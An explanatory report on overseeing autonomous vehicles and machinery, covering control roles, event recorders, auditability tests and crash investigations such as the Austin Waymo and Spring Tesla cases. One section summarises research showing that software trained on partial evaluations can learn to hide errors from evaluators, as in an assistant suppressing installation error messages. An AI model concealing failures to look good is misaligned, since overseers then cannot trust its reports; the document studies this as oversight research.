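# Human oversight of autonomous vehicles and machinery when cameras and logs do not show the cab: monitoring, auditing and recording

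## What oversight of an autonomous machine has to establish

An autonomous machine is a car, truck, excavator or haul truck that software can partly or fully control. When such a machine injures someone or breaks a traffic law, a police officer, an insurer, a regulator or a site manager has to establish who was driving. In an ordinary car, it is nearly always the person in the driver's seat. An autonomous machine may have a person in the cab, another at a desk several states away and software that steers, and control can pass between them in seconds. Often no camera faces the seat and the log holds only a few entries. The place where rescuers find a body is also weak evidence. When rescuers reached a crashed Tesla in Spring, Texas, in 2021, nobody was behind the wheel, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2021) found that both front seats were occupied at the time of the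 crash. The driver had apparently moved to the back afterwards (Fortune, 2023).

The question can be hard to answer even when the facts are fairly well known. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Jaguar run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, came upon a school bus loading children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped, and its software sent a human agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Software did all the steering, but a person more than a thousand miles away gave it false information just before the car moved. The NTSB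 has yet to determine whether the answer caused the car to move.

The operator is whoever or whatever controls the machine at a given moment, whether a person in the cab, a remote person or software. An operating position is a seat in the cab or a remote desk from which a person controls the machine or could take control of it. When the operator is software, every operating position can be empty.

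### The arrangements of control

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Driver assistance systems are Level 2 or below. Their software steers, brakes or accelerates, but a human remains the driver. Under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rule on such systems (UNECE, 2024), they "support — but do not replace — a driver", who does the rest of the driving and supervises both the system and the road. The operator is therefore the person in the driver's seat, even when their hands are off the wheel.

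An automated driving system, or ADS, is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. At Level 3, the software becomes the operator when the ADS comes on, but the person in the driver's seat has to be ready to take over. The table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide to the SAE scale, calls this person a "fallback-ready user". After the software asks for a takeover, it keeps driving while the person looks up, finds the wheel and works out what is going on. If harm occurs in that interval, it is hard to establish who the operator was, because a difference of a second or two in the timing can change the answer.

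A Level 4 system does all the driving within a restricted area or set of conditions, and if something fails, it has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop without relying on a person to take over. The software is the operator, and anyone on board is a passenger. The only operating position in use, if the company has one, is at a remote desk.

Developers who are still testing such software usually put a safety operator in the vehicle to watch the automation and intervene when needed. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) calls this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". The software is the operator until this person brakes or takes the wheel. Under driver assistance, the person is the operator from the start, but in both cases a bystander would see one person in the front seat of a car that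 steers itself.

Remote assistance is advice or permission that a distant person sends to the machine while the software keeps control of its motion. The agent in Michigan was doing this, so the software in Austin remained the operator and the agent's desk was not an operating position. In remote driving, a distant person directly controls the steering, braking or tools. That person becomes the operator, and the remote desk becomes the operating position. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), a European glossary entry that reproduces SAE's definition, says the remote driver has authority to overrule the ADS and that remote driving "is not driving automation."

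Companies fall on both sides of this line. In February 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven of them about their remote staff, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, sets out the replies. Nearly all said that their staff only advise. Tesla said that its staff can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. A Tesla log entry recording that a remote session was open would therefore not show who the operator was.

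Standards bodies also define remote driving differently. The definition from the British standards institution BSI (2023) includes merely watching the road from beyond line of sight "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". On that wording, a person who watches a screen with one hand over a stop button is a remote driver even if they never press it. SAE's definition requires the person to perform some of the driving in real time, so it probably excludes the same person as long as the software does all the driving.

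Off the road, an autonomous machine usually works alone in a quarry, mine or field while someone outside its work area oversees it. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation calls this person a supervisor. According to a summary by the farm-machinery association CEMA, the regulation's rules for autonomous mobile machinery require the machine to send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it. HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communications equipment, adds that the information must reach the supervisor remotely. While the machine works, the software is its operator. The supervisor's console is a limited operating position, since it can stop an excavator but need not have controls to move the bucket.

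One event can involve several of these arrangements. A Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked from 17 miles per hour and hit a child, who had minor injuries. A remote assistance agent then called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The directions sound like assistance, but Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports the company's statement that only its Event Response Team, based in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle, and "move" may mean something closer to driving. An investigator would have to establish separately who or what was operating the car during the approach, the impact and the move to the kerb.

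### Monitoring while the machine works, auditing afterwards

Oversight covers two tasks that people often confuse. In live monitoring, a person or a device watches the machine while it works and can intervene to prevent harm. An audit reconstructs events afterwards, so it can only explain harm that has already happened, although the explanation may prevent the next accident.

Equipment that works for live checks may be useless for audits, and vice versa. A driver monitoring system, which uses sensors to estimate whether the person in the seat is attentive, can sound a warning in time to avert a crash but may keep no recording. An event data recorder saves a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash but cannot help prevent it. In Austin, the live check failed because a human gave the wrong answer after the car stopped and sent the right question. The audit has better evidence, partly by luck,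 because the bus had outside cameras meant to catch drivers who ignore its stop arms.

Live monitoring also tends to involve less watching than the term suggests. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one agent for roughly every 43 cars. One person can't watch 43 roads at once, so agents can mostly only respond when a car requests help, and a car may never do so if its software has confidently misread the scene.

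### What an audit has to find out

The UN working group on vehicle recorders defines a recorder's purpose fairly narrowly. In *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, its co-chair, Doherty (2021), says the purpose is to establish the cause of a crash and identify "the status of the automated/autonomous driving system and the status of the driver". In the Austin case, a recorder would correctly list the system as "active" and the driver as "none", but it would omit the agent's "No". An audit needs answers to five questions, and the Austin incident shows what is needed to answer each one.

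1. Who had control? In Austin it was the software from beginning to end, because an agent who supplies information does not take over any of the driving.

2. What could that operator perceive? For software this means what the sensors picked up and how the program classified it. The same question applies to anyone who advised the operator. Senator Markey's office raised the possibility that a slow connection had given the agent an outdated view. Waymo's own figure for its domestic agents is a one-way delay of 150 milliseconds, which seems far too short to hide a bus that stood with its arms out while several cars went by. If the average held that morning, the size and sharpness of the image on the agent's screen matter more, and so does the time the agent had to look at it.

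3. What did the operator command? The commands here are to brake, to wait and to go, with the prompt and the reply between them. Waymo told the senator that its ADS can reject suggestions from an agent. A full record would therefore show whether the software weighed the "No" against its own sensor data or simply took it.

4. What did the machine do? Commands and motion need separate evidence, since brakes can fail and a hydraulic arm can move later or further than its operator intended. In Austin the video settles the motion: the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it was one of six that passed the bus.

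5. Which version of the software and of the instructions applied? On 10 December 2025 Waymo had notified the US road safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, during a federal inquiry into its cars passing school buses. The Austin incident came a month later. Whether the update had failed or had yet to reach that car makes a large difference to what anyone should fix. The agents' written guidance on school buses, and its date, belong under the same question.

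### The kinds of record

No single record answers all five. The two that the law most often requires are the event data recorder (EDR) and the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). An EDR typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags (Chen and Hynd, 2025, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*), so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no data. A DSSAD keeps time-stamped flags showing when the ADS came on, requested a takeover, began an emergency manoeuvre, or detected a collision or a severe fault. Newer designs also save detailed data from before and after a triggering event, such as a collision. The draft UN rule is to require images from the seven seconds before and after the event, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page in an online catalogue of the UN forum's working papers.

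| Record | What it shows | What it omits | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | Vehicle data such as speed for a few seconds around a crash | Many light impacts; usually, whether a person or software gave the commands | Whoever has the vehicle, since the device stays in it |
| DSSAD | When the ADS was active, its takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and faults | What a person in the seat noticed; what a remote agent saw | The vehicle's owner or maker, with access for authorised bodies |
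| Engineering log | Sensor data, the software's reading of the scene, its planned path | Whatever the developer deletes; often the people in the cab | The developer |
| Driver monitoring output | An estimate of whether the person was attentive | Whether the person understood the scene; everything, if the system keeps no recording | The vehicle's maker or the fleet owner |
| Cab video | Who sat where, and what their hands and eyes did | The state of the software; often the view outside | The fleet owner, employer or camera supplier |
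| Control-room record | Prompts, replies, their times, any remote driving commands | The image on the agent's screen, unless the firm saves it | The firm that runs the service, or its contractor |
| Outside witnesses | How the machine moved, and what others nearby did | Who or what had control | Bus operators, shops, bystanders |

Chen and Hynd, of the British transport consultancy TRL, see a direct legal use for the flags. If a DSSAD confirms that the ADS was in control, in Great Britain the company responsible for the system is liable and the person in the driver's seat is not. This works well when only the ADS or the person in the seat could have been in control, but less well when a third person, at a desk, has also influenced the driving.

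The engineering log is by far the most detailed of these records, and its size is one reason a developer might not keep all of it. Cameras on an autonomous vehicle produce 20 to 40 megabytes a second, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, produces another 10 to 70, according to *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alhabib and Yadav, 2024). Together they produce 108 to 396 gigabytes per hour of driving. The log is also the record an injured person is least likely to see without the developer's cooperation.

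### Where accountability fails

An accountability gap exists when a machine has caused harm but the evidence or the rules are inadequate to hold anyone accountable for it. Philosophers debate a related gap, in which the record is complete but nobody seems to deserve the blame. Accountability gaps have three sources, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes the evidence is missing because the airbags did not deploy and the event data recorder (EDR) saved nothing, because no camera faced the seat, or because the control room kept the agent's reply but not the image that prompted it. Only a better recorder, fitted before the accident, can prevent these gaps.

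Companies sometimes withhold evidence that exists. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. That is a fleet-wide statistic, and the same companies might still give an investigator the file on a particular crash. But they also hold the engineering logs and control-room records, so an outsider who gets nothing from them may be unable to tell whether the data never existed or the company is withholding it. When a company withholds data, someone needs the legal power to demand it, because a better recorder would make no difference.

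Sometimes the facts are all known, but the rules do not define the terms needed to classify them. The UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS) in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to governments in a notice dated 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. The draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination, according to a proposal for a second version summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The undefined terms include "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". The drafting group had failed to agree on definitions, and a later paper, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation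 document*, proposes to explain that the two terms were never meant to differ. Both would cover cases in which the ADS needs support for "tactical functions" (roughly, decisions such as whether to wait or go) while it continues to perform the entire driving task.

That is hard to reconcile with Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, which describes an active ADS as performing the full tactical and operational functions by itself. Whether a car may pass a school bus seems clearly to be a tactical decision. On one reading, the agent in Michigan supported that decision, and on the other, the software made it alone. Even a perfect recording could not establish which reading is legally correct.

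## Testing whether the available record can answer the question

Checking first whether a log could answer the question can save an investigator weeks of study. The check requires only a list of what the recorder stores, not data from the accident. The investigator writes down every account of the event that the physical facts allow, along with the entries each would have left. Accounts that give different answers but leave the same entries are indistinguishable histories. Further study of the record cannot separate them, so the investigator has to look elsewhere for evidence that would differ between them.

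### A sudden stop with three possible causes

Suppose a quarry truck runs on an ADS, and a safety operator in the cab and a remote driver can also brake it. The truck stops hard on an empty road and the pickup behind runs into it. The recorder stores the truck's speed, its brake pressure and whether the ADS is active. The ADS switches itself off after any hard stop, whatever the cause, so the record looks the same whether the ADS, the safety operator or the remote driver braked. The last three columns of the table show signals that the recorder could have stored but did not.

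| Who or what braked | Existing record | Brake pedal in the cab | Brake command received from the desk | Brake request from the ADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Speed falls, pressure rises, ADS switches off | Still | None | Yes |
| Person in the cab | The same | Moves | None | None |
| Remote driver | The same | Still | Yes | None |

Each pair of accounts needs only one added signal:

- Software or person in the cab: the pedal signal or the ADS request.
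- Software or remote driver: the desk command or the ADS request.
- Person in the cab or remote driver: the pedal signal or the desk command.

No single yes-or-no signal separates all three accounts, but any two of these signals do. If the record held only the pedal and the desk command, an investigator would attribute the braking to the software whenever both were blank. Both would also be blank if a faulty valve raised the brake pressure with no command from anyone, and the investigator would then wrongly blame the software. The ADS request is the only signal in the table that separates the software from the valve.

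Even an accurate record can fail to answer the question if its entries are too far apart. For example, if the recorder writes one entry a second, and the person in the cab and the software both brake within the same second, nobody will be able to tell from the record who braked first.

In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told deputies that the car was on Autopilot, according to Atkins (2026), in *Video appears to show Tesla speeding, jumping curb*. NTSB's preliminary account, in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), also reports that the driver had engaged the car's driver assistance. But according to data from the car, the driver then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. If the car had recorded only whether the system was engaged, its data would not have contradicted the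 driver's account. Even the pedal data can't show whether the driver meant to accelerate, since a driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake would produce the same reading.

### The same test in symbols

Let H be the set of histories that could have happened. The recorder turns each history h into a record r(h), and the audit question has a correct answer q(h) for each history. The record can answer the question if, for every pair of histories h and h′ in H,

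r(h) = r(h′) implies q(h) = q(h′).

A recorder can answer a question if histories with different answers always leave different records. At the quarry, all three accounts leave the same record (r has one value) but give different answers to "who braked?" (q has three values), so the recorder cannot answer that question. The same recorder can answer "Did the truck slow down before the pickup hit it?", so whether a record is adequate depends on the question.

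Most of the risk is in H, the list of possible causes. Anyone who leaves the faulty valve off the list can turn a failed test into a pass without changing the recorder. A manufacturer may not think of a software fault, and an employer may not think of a remote driver who had been on shift for eleven hours. It therefore helps if people with opposed interests each add to the list.

The condition covers every record that the recorder might produce, but an investigator with one accident needs only that accident's record to answer the question. It does so if every history that could have produced it gives the same answer. A recorder that fails the condition can still sometimes produce such a record. If the ADS flag at the quarry had read "inactive" for an hour before the stop, and the flag was reliable, the investigator could have ruled out the software.

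### Diagnosability, or how long the answer may take

Control engineers have a version of this test for machines that keep running. Meera Sampath and four colleagues published it in 1995. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces it to two industrial problems. Ford wanted to detect faulty parts while a car was on the road, and Johnson Controls, a maker of heating and ventilation systems, had components that were hard to reach. Both companies had few sensors to work with. The engineers described each machine as a discrete-event system, which moves from state to state through distinct events, such as a valve opening or a pump stopping. Sensors detect only some of these events.

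An event f that no sensor reports is diagnosable if an observer can detect every occurrence with certainty within a bounded number of later events. More exactly, there must be a number n such that, whenever a sequence s containing f is followed by a continuation t of at least n events, every possible sequence with the same observable events as s followed by t also contains f.

Suppose f is a remote driver taking over the quarry truck, which the log does not record. The truck logs "move" and "stop" alternately, whether software or a remote driver is in control, and a takeover can happen only while the truck is stationary. If the control desk ends every remote session after two moves and the truck then logs "session closed", the entries after a takeover are move, stop, move, stop, closed. The first four entries are consistent with either software or a remote driver, and the fifth shows that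 a takeover happened, so n is 5. If the remote driver can instead keep the session open indefinitely, the log can keep alternating between "move" and "stop", and no n is large enough. The takeover is then not diagnosable, even if nearly every session ends within an hour.

Someone supervising the truck live may not be able to wait for five events. An auditor can, but waiting only helps if the recorder keeps running until the bound is reached. The definition assumes that another event always follows, and a crash can end the sequence. If the truck hits someone during the second move and loses power, it never logs "session closed", and a takeover that is diagnosable under the definition remains hidden.

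Nobody can write a table like the quarry one by hand for a machine with thousands of states, but a computer can do the same comparison automatically. Lafortune and colleagues recount that in the early 2000s two groups independently found a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The computer searches two copies of the model for a pair of runs with identical observable events, only one of which contains the fault.

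Remote operation adds delay. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) extends the definition to reports that arrive late, requiring that an observer can tell a faulty sequence from a healthy one despite the lag. If a report takes at most D seconds and each step of the machine takes T seconds, the observer runs at most D/T steps behind, rounded up. For example, with a delay of half a second and steps 0.2 seconds apart, the observer is up to three steps behind.

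Privacy researchers want the opposite property, opacity. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) defines a system as opaque if an outside observer can never determine with certainty whether it is, was or will be in a secret state. Lafortune and colleagues describe this as stronger than a lack of diagnosability, roughly because opacity hides every occurrence of an event, while an event is undiagnosable if even one occurrence can stay hidden. An employer who promises workers that the record will never reveal who sat in the cab cannot expect an auditor to learn it from that record.

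### The empty seat in Spring, Texas

Most crash investigators can't expect certainty, so they weigh evidence that might be wrong, as the NTSB did after the Tesla crash in Spring, Texas.

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a 2019 Tesla Model S left its owner's home and travelled about 550 feet before it ran off the road at a curve, sideswiped one tree and hit another. The impact damaged the battery and started a fire, and both men in the car died, according to the NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*. Rescuers found the passenger in the front and the owner in the left rear seat. Constable Mark Herman said his unfinished investigation was finding "no one at the wheel", the Dallas Express reports. A relative said the owner had jumped into the back at the start of the drive.

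Two main accounts could explain why the owner's body was in the rear seat. Either he drove into the tree and climbed into the back afterwards, or he changed seats soon after setting off and Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was steering.

The fire destroyed the storage device inside the infotainment console and damaged the restraint control module, according to NTSB's *Preliminary Report*. That module held the event data recorder (EDR). The agency's laboratory repaired it with help from the module's manufacturer and downloaded the data, according to the NTSB update quoted in Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot vindicated by event data in highly publicized fatal crash*. Other evidence came from the owner's home security camera, which showed the start of the trip, and from the steering wheel in the wreck.

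| Evidence | If the owner was driving | If the driver's seat was empty and Autopilot was on |
|---|---|---|
| Home camera: the owner gets into the driver's seat, and the car pulls out slowly, then accelerates out of view | Expected | Possible, if he changed seats afterwards |
| EDR: both front seats occupied, both belts buckled | Expected | Someone could buckle a belt over an empty seat, but the occupancy reading must be false |
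| EDR: accelerator pedal as high as 98.8 percent | Fits a driver speeding | Something else must have pressed the pedal |
| EDR: top speed of 67 mph | Fits a driver speeding | Far above what cruise control allowed on that road |
| Steering wheel deformed by an impact | Expected | Something else must have struck it |
| No lane lines on the road | Makes no difference | Autopilot's steering could not engage |

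The entries on speed and lane lines are based on tests investigators ran on the same road with a car of the same model. The final report, as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla is cleared in highly publicized fatal crash*, says cruise control could engage there but limited the car to about 30 mph and accelerated it less than the crashed car's EDR data showed. The tests were valuable partly because they confirmed information from Tesla, which had an obvious interest in the answer.

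Ruling out Autopilot did not show that anyone was in the driver's seat, because the passenger could have reached across to the pedal. The occupancy reading, the bent steering wheel and the timing all count against that. The car sped up from 39 to 67 mph, reached that peak two seconds before impact and hit the second tree at 57 mph, according to Krisher (2023), in *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*, and Engadget's *NTSB*. If the 39 mph reading comes from the start of the EDR's five-second recording, the car covered roughly 400 feet while the recorder listed the driver's seat as occupied. The owner would have had only the first few seconds of the trip to change seats, after the camera lost sight of him and while the car was accelerating.

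Krisher reports that the autopsy listed smoke inhalation among the owner's causes of death, which suggests that he was still breathing after the impact and might have been able to move. The NTSB concluded that he was probably driving and moved afterwards. It gave the probable cause of the crash as his speed and loss of control, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

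Bayes' rule can combine evidence of this kind. After a new piece of evidence, the odds of one account against another equal the previous odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first account is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose an officer who has seen the empty seat is 99 percent sure that nobody was in it at the crash, so the odds that someone was are 1 to 99. Suppose also that the EDR readings would turn up with probability 0.8 if someone was driving and 0.02 if the seat was empty, a ratio of 40, and that the damage to the steering wheel has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.03, a ratio of 20. Multiplying the odds by both ratios gives 800 to 99, or about 8 to 1, so the officer should now be about 89 percent sure that someone was in the driver's seat.

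With the EDR alone the figure would be 29 percent, and with the steering wheel alone 17 percent. Given these numbers, a reasonable officer would still have believed the seat was empty if the fire had completely destroyed the module. Fires do sometimes leave no usable data. Investigators recovered none from either vehicle's recording modules after a collision in Andrews, Texas, according to NTSB's *Pickup Truck Centerline Crossover Collision with Transit Van and Postcrash Fire*.

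The calculation counts the EDR once, although it gave separate readings for the seat, the belt and the pedal, because all three came from the same repaired module. Heat damage that corrupted one reading might have corrupted the others, so multiplying three ratios as if they were independent would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

### What a blank entry is worth

The same rule applies to missing data. The loss of the storage device in Spring was a great nuisance, but it was not evidence of who was driving. Its likelihood ratio was about 1, because the fire would have destroyed the device whoever was driving.

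The ratio changes when the loss depends on what the data would have shown. A company might lose 2 percent of its logs by accident and discard half of the rest when they show its software at fault. A log would then be missing with probability 0.51 if the software was at fault and 0.02 if it was not, so a missing log would multiply the odds of fault by about 25. These figures are also invented, and an investigator would need some evidence of the company's habits before using anything like them. Courts have their own rules for drawing such inferences.

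Blanks inside a record need the same care. A "0" in the field for the driver's seat can mean three things:

- Not recorded: the vehicle has no sensor in that seat, or the recorder never stored its output.
- Recorded as absent: a working sensor checked the seat and detected nobody.
- Sensor failed: the sensor was there, but its wire had broken or its reading made no sense.

A "0" is good evidence of an empty seat only if it comes from a working sensor. Suppose a working sensor records "0" for 95 percent of empty seats and, by mistake, for 5 percent of occupied ones. A "0" is then 19 times as likely from an empty seat as from an occupied one. If one sensor in ten is dead, and the recorder also writes "0" for those, the ratio drops to about 6.6. If the vehicle never had a sensor, a "0" is equally likely either way, so it gives no evidence about the seat even though it looks the same on the printout.

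Sampath and her colleagues dealt with this by treating sensor failure as another unobservable event. An investigator can similarly add "seat occupied, sensor dead" to the list of possible histories. At the quarry, "no brake command received from the desk" could mean that the remote driver never braked, or that the driver braked while the part of the recorder that logs commands was down. Investigators could tell these apart if the recorder used a separate code for each kind of blank and regularly logged that the sensor was working.

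### When the operator learns from the record

Once someone trains or grades the driving software on the record, the record is no longer just a by-product of what the machine did. Suppose the quarry's owner compares versions of the software by their number of hard-braking entries and keeps the one with the fewest. A version that detects people earlier will have few entries, but so will one that brakes just below the threshold for an entry, or one that doesn't brake for people at all and has so far been lucky. The owner can't tell these versions apart from the count, and if the bad ones are easier to arrive at, the owner will tend to end up with one of them.

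*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of the software's attempts at a task, an algorithm infers from their choices how much each attempt is worth, and the software learns to maximise that inferred value. In one example, an assistant has two programs to install and can suppress error messages, while the evaluator sees only a log. When the log has no message about the second program, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks concealment unlikely enough, hiding errors scores best. In experiments with a simulated evaluator, the software switched to hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted.

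Let s be everything that happened during an attempt, O(s) the part the evaluator sees, and G(s) the attempt's true value. The evaluator forms a belief about which histories could have produced O(s) and judges the attempt by G_obs(s), the average of G over those histories. The algorithm is built on the false assumption that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G, and the software learns to do what looks good. The evaluator overestimates the attempt when G_obs(s) is greater than G(s) and underestimates it when G_obs(s) is smaller.

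Lang and colleagues compare a policy (a way of behaving) that is truly best but does not look best with one that looks best but is not. They prove that the second must show at least one of two faults relative to the first. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the software more on average, and the software's apparent score is higher. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the software less, but its work is worse because it puts effort into being seen to do well. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

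On a building site, an excavator might show deceptive inflation by keeping its riskiest swings out of the camera's view. It might show overjustification by halting for every shadow, which would fill its log with evidence of caution but leave the trench unfinished. A manager can't avoid both problems simply by becoming more suspicious, because in the experiments a trusting evaluator encouraged concealment, while an overly sceptical one encouraged a needless display of detail.

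The proof assumes that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons to learn from, that the same history always produces the same observation, and that the software has access to the full state of its world. It also assumes that the evaluator chooses between attempts with a particular kind of randomness, favouring the better-looking one more strongly as the gap between them widens. The theorem gives no result when the best policy also looks best.

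Correcting the algorithm helps, but not always. If it knows exactly what the evaluator sees and believes, it can try to infer G from the feedback. Lang and colleagues show that some different values of G may still produce identical feedback, so more feedback cannot distinguish them. This is the same problem as indistinguishable histories, except that the unknown is what the evaluator wants. In four small tests, the corrected method found the best behaviour three times and the standard method never did, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

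Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as evidence beyond toy examples that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have partial information or too little time. Those studies concern language models, and the closest case to a machine in Lang and colleagues' survey is from 2017, when evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

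How far this applies to trucks and excavators depends on how a developer trains and selects the software. The theorem covers learning from human comparisons, including a popular shortcut called direct preference optimization. It does not cover software that learns to imitate human drivers, or that trains in a simulator where the score comes from the complete simulated scene. A truck's sensors also capture much less of its surroundings than the theorem assumes, and the software can hardly learn to conceal a near miss with a worker the sensors never detected. However, Lang and colleagues also assume that the software cannot directly control what the evaluator sees. Driving software that writes its own log breaks that assumption, which probably makes the problem worse.

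The pressure does seem to carry over, because it requires only that the record leave out some of the conduct and that someone reward the record. An owner who chooses software by its incident counts applies that pressure gradually with each release, however the software was trained. As one remedy, Lang and colleagues mention combining low-effort partial evaluations with some full ones that take more work. A truck fleet could do this by reviewing the complete sensor data from randomly chosen hours, including hours in which nothing triggered the recorder.

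People respond to the same pressure. A safety operator whose bonus depends on triggering few driver-monitoring alerts can learn to keep their eyes on the road while thinking about something else.

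## Supervising the machine while it works

To prevent harm, a supervisor must notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and act before the machine hits anything. A person in the cab has the best view and can act fastest, but people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. Driver monitoring systems measure things that usually accompany supervision, such as force on the steering wheel or the direction of the eyes, because no device measures supervision itself. A driver can apply force to the wheel or look at the road without supervising the machine.

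### What a driver monitoring system measures

Ford's BlueCruise is a driver assistance system with a mode that requires hands on the wheel and a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways. Early in 2024, two Fords in the hands-free mode were in crashes that killed three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) covers these crashes and explains how BlueCruise checks on the driver.

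In the hands-required mode, a sensor measures steering torque, the twisting force that hands put on the wheel. If it detects none for 15 seconds, a warning appears on the instrument panel. Torque is weak evidence of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel and read a phone. Some drivers hang a weight on the wheel, and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety now tests whether this works. In one study of everyday driving cited by the NTSB, drivers using a hands-required system got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. At that rate, many of them probably start nudging the wheel just to silence the warning.

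In both modes, a camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face. Software estimates head position and eye direction, then assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windshield, the instrument panel, the central screen or the footwells. Only looking at the windshield counts as attentive. After looking elsewhere for five seconds in a row, the driver gets a visual warning and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the visual warning comes first and the chime follows three seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning the driver can feel. As a last resort, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

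The five-second timer resets whenever the software detects 0.2 seconds of forward gaze. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five for an entire trip without triggering an alert.

Monitoring gaze has other weaknesses. Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature detects drowsiness from how a person steers, so it doesn't work while the software is steering, when drowsiness is at least as dangerous. The camera also can't distinguish a driver who is daydreaming with open eyes from an attentive one.

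Sunglasses, a hat brim or a hand can hide the driver's eyes from the camera. Software can fall back on head position, but that misses a driver who faces forward and looks down at their lap. If the software counts a hidden face as attentive, a driver can defeat it with a piece of tape over the camera. Counting every hidden face as distracted would trigger so many warnings in low sun that drivers would come to hate the system. A better design would probably treat a blocked camera as a failed sensor, tell the driver, and end hands-free driving if the view does not come back.

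### Two drivers the software rated attentive

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither its driver nor its software had braked or steered away.

The monitoring module saved five readings a second of the driver's gaze for the last five seconds. He looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He had been following directions to a charging station. The software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because each glance at the road reset the timer. The module also saved one photograph, taken two seconds before impact, in which his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. A second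 module should have recorded what the car's sensors detected ahead, but it saved nothing, possibly because the crash cut its power.

Data the car had sent to Ford show two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was clearly visible for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. It was therefore already in view, roughly 880 feet ahead, when the second alert sounded. The driver presumably looked up, since the warnings did not escalate, but he still failed to recognise a stationary car. The NTSB thinks the main clue would have been the Honda's image growing as he approached, and a 0.4-second glance leaves little time to notice that.

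Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates cars for safety, reserves its top ratings for cars with stricter monitoring. These cars must warn the driver after a three-second look away, or when shorter looks away total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The three-second limit would have given the San Antonio driver his last alert at least two seconds, or about 220 feet, earlier. The benefit of the 10-second limit is less clear. The NTSB says he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but it seems to include the full length of a look that was nearly over when that period began. Counting only the part within the period gives 10 to 13 seconds, and one steady look at the road between the alerts would have reset the count.

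Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode drove at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia and hit two stopped vehicles, killing the drivers of both. This time the software recorded with high confidence that the driver's eyes were on the windshield for the full five seconds. The one photograph shows her facing forward with both eyes open and one hand around a dark object at the top of the steering wheel.

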